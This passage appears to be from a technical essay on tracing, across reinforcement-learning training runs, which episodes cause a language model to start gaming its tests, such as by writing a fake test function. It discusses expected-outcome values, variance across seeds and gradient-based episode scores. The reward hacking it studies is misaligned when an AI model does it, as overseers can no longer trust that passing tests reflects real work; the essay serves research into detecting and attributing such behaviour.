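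V(t) can differ from the model's score at round t. After round 60, for example, the policy might still game its tests in only 2% of its answers, even though 85% of continuations end with a model that has the disposition. Deng and colleagues measure onset as when half the sampled episodes exploit the loophole, which could be much later than when V rises.

A model's behaviour can also change completely while V barely moves. If 95% of seeds lead to gaming, V starts at 0.95 and can rise by only 0.05, even if the rate of gaming goes from 1% to 99% during the run. V also barely moves if every run climbs gradually to about the same final score. The engineer would then find no decisive round, and should look for the cause in the procedure.

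The method can also show when seeds part ways. Before round t, the expected value of V(t) is V(t−1), so the changes average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. It follows that

Var(Y) = Σ from t = 1 to T of E[(V(t) − V(t−1))²]

where the variance is over seeds that share the same starting model. If she repeats the procedure on several runs, the average squared changes show which part of training accounts for the differences between their final scores. She would first have to subtract the variance that comes from using few continuations.

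### Why a jump in V is not the effect of deleting an episode

V(t) is the expected score given what the policy produced in round t, and V(t−1) averages that score over everything it could have produced. The difference between them therefore depends on how surprising the output was.

Suppose 80% of runs end in gaming if round 45 contains a certain rewarded exploit, 30% do if it doesn't, and giving the exploit zero weight has the same result as never sampling it. Removing the exploit then lowers the chance of gaming by 50 percentage points, however likely the exploit was. The change in V depends on that likelihood. If the policy had a 2% chance of producing the exploit, V was 0.31 beforehand and rises by 0.49 when the exploit occurs. If the chance was 90%, V was already 0.75 and rises by only 0.05.

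In the second case, V falls by 0.45 in the runs where the exploit does not appear. An engineer who looked for the round in which one of those models became honest would find nothing unusual in that round's logs, because the important fact is that an expected episode is missing.

A round also contains many episodes, so a jump of 0.49 reflects the whole batch of perhaps 256 answers and any randomness in the choice of prompts. To examine one answer, she can keep the other 255, sample many replacements from that round's policy, and continue training from each version. The difference in average scores measures the effect of the fake test function relative to what the policy would typically have written. Alternatively, she can give the episode zero weight, which yields the conditional average effect.

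Running 20 continuations for each of the 256 answers would mean more than 5,000 runs, so she needs a less compute-intensive way to choose which answers to test.

### Methods that score individual episodes

Very little work traces a language model's disposition to particular episodes, and the closest methods measure something more local than the per-run effect on the finished model. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score every episode during training with Proximal Policy Optimization. They want to remove episodes in which a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. For an episode e, the score is

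score(e) = ∇L(e) · ∇L_val

where L(e) is the training loss on the episode, L_val is the model's loss on a set of human-preferred solutions, and both gradients use the current weights. A small step of size η along the episode's own gradient lowers the validation loss by about η times the score. Shu and colleagues discard episodes with negative scores and weight the others in proportion to their scores.

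The score is a first-order estimate of one episode's effect on one update in one run. Computing it requires no retraining and uses no later data. Rege classifies such local methods as proxies for short-horizon effects.

The filter seems to work as a training method. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the share of exactly correct answers was 5.7 to 12.6 points higher than with ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization for the five models tested. But this is the effect of filtering throughout training, so it doesn't show that any particular episode changed the finished model. The reported errors also seem to come from running each trained model five times, so they may leave out variation between training seeds.

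The engineer could adapt the score by replacing the human-preferred solutions with answers that game tests. A high score for her fake test function would mean that it pushed the weights towards gaming tests at that step, which is a good reason to shortlist it. It wouldn't mean that the final model depended on it, since each of 100 interchangeable exploits could score highly.

Hu and colleagues apply a similar one-round score to a specific behaviour in a small simulated driving task. They score single time steps against the log-probability that the policy slows down when it is close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the highest-scoring steps came from almost any situation in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly. Later, they came mostly from situations that resembled the target situation. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and mainly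 noise. The kind of experience that strengthens a behaviour can therefore change during a run, so the engineer should compare her episode with others from about the same time.

Deng and colleagues attribute gaming to prompts instead of episodes. Their simulator records only how many answers to each prompt are correct, exploit the loophole or do neither, so two exploits on the same prompt are interchangeable. Its predictions of the median onset of gaming were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs. The details of individual exploits therefore seem to add little to a forecast of when gaming will usually take over, though they could still matter a great deal to a particular run.

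### Whether a cause that depends on luck is still a cause

The engineer can count an episode identified by rerunning one training run as a cause, even if with another seed it would not have occurred or would have had no consequence. A critic could object that such an episode is only an accident of the noise, but a cause of a single event doesn't have to produce the same result whenever something like it happens. Buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, makes the owner rich even though buying that ticket was an accident.

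This reply is convincing when the chance event was whether the episode occurred. In the engineer's test, the result hardly depended on later random draws. The policy may have had a tiny chance of writing that fake test function, but once it did, gaming was likely.

The objection is stronger when the outcome depended on chance after the episode. If 52% of continuations end in gaming with the episode and 50% without it, removing it may still turn her model honest under one particular coupling. But in a run that amplifies small changes, removing almost any other episode could do the same. The fake test function would then be one of thousands of equally important causes, so her manager would learn almost nothing from hearing about it.

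She can check for this with a similar test to the one that uses random changes to the saved weights, but instead give zero weight to other episodes from the same round, one at a time and with the same coupling. If the model still games after each of twenty such removals, she has good reason to single out the fake test function, no matter how unlikely the policy was to write it.
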